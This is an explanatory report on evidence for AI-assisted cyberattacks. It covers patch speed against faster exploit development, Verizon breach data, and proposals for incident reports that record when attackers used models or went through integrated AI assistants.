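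Government agencies have put more weight on speed, both in the Five Eyes statement and in Haigh's advice to deal with flaws within hours. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), also emphasizes speed more than the summary by Verizon's researchers does. According to the release, attackers are using AI to cut the time defenders have to respond "from months to mere hours", but it gives no measurements to support this.

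Faster exploit development alone can put organisations that patch slowly at risk. Suppose a company installs a patch after 43 days, the median in Verizon's data. If attackers need 60 days to build an exploit, the company is safe. If an AI model lets them build it in five, the company is exposed for 38 days. A company that patches within three days is safe in both cases.

The dispute therefore depends partly on how many organisations can carry out basic security quickly enough. Lee's advice is sound for those that can. But *Security Stagflation*, also published by her organisation, the Center for Internet Security, uses Verizon's repair times to argue that reports of flaws are growing faster than the capacity to deal with them. The figures up to 2025 fit the view that AI mostly helped with familiar attacks. They also show that organisations were getting slower at repairs just before exploits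 became much cheaper to build.

### What incident reports should record

Incident reports would provide better evidence if they recorded whether the attacker used a model, how investigators know, and at which stages it helped. They should distinguish "no" from "unknown", because investigators often can't tell whether a model was used. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how MITRE's catalogue could cover agents' behaviour, which would give investigators a common way to describe it.

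Records of which attacks involved AI models would help distinguish additional attacks from old ones carried out with new tools. Suppose attacks involving models rise from 100 to 600 a year while other attacks fall from 900 to 400. The total is still 1,000, and attackers may have switched tools. If the other attacks stay at 900 instead, the total rises to 1,500, and the additional 500 are much more likely to be due to AI. Reports should also record whether the victim had installed the relevant patches and protected its logins, because researchers need that information to tell whether basic security still stops these attacks.

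Verizon's latest data doesn't isolate breaches that involve AI built into products. Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30%, but that figure covers every kind of supplier. Verizon also found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, but an employee who pastes source code into a chatbot might leak the code without giving the chatbot access to the company's systems.

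To measure the effect of integration, researchers would need incident reports that record whether the attacker went through an assistant or its supplier, which permissions that gave her, and what she reached with them. They could then compare losses between similar companies that gave their assistants wide access and those that gave them narrow access. They would also need to know how many companies of each kind had no incident.
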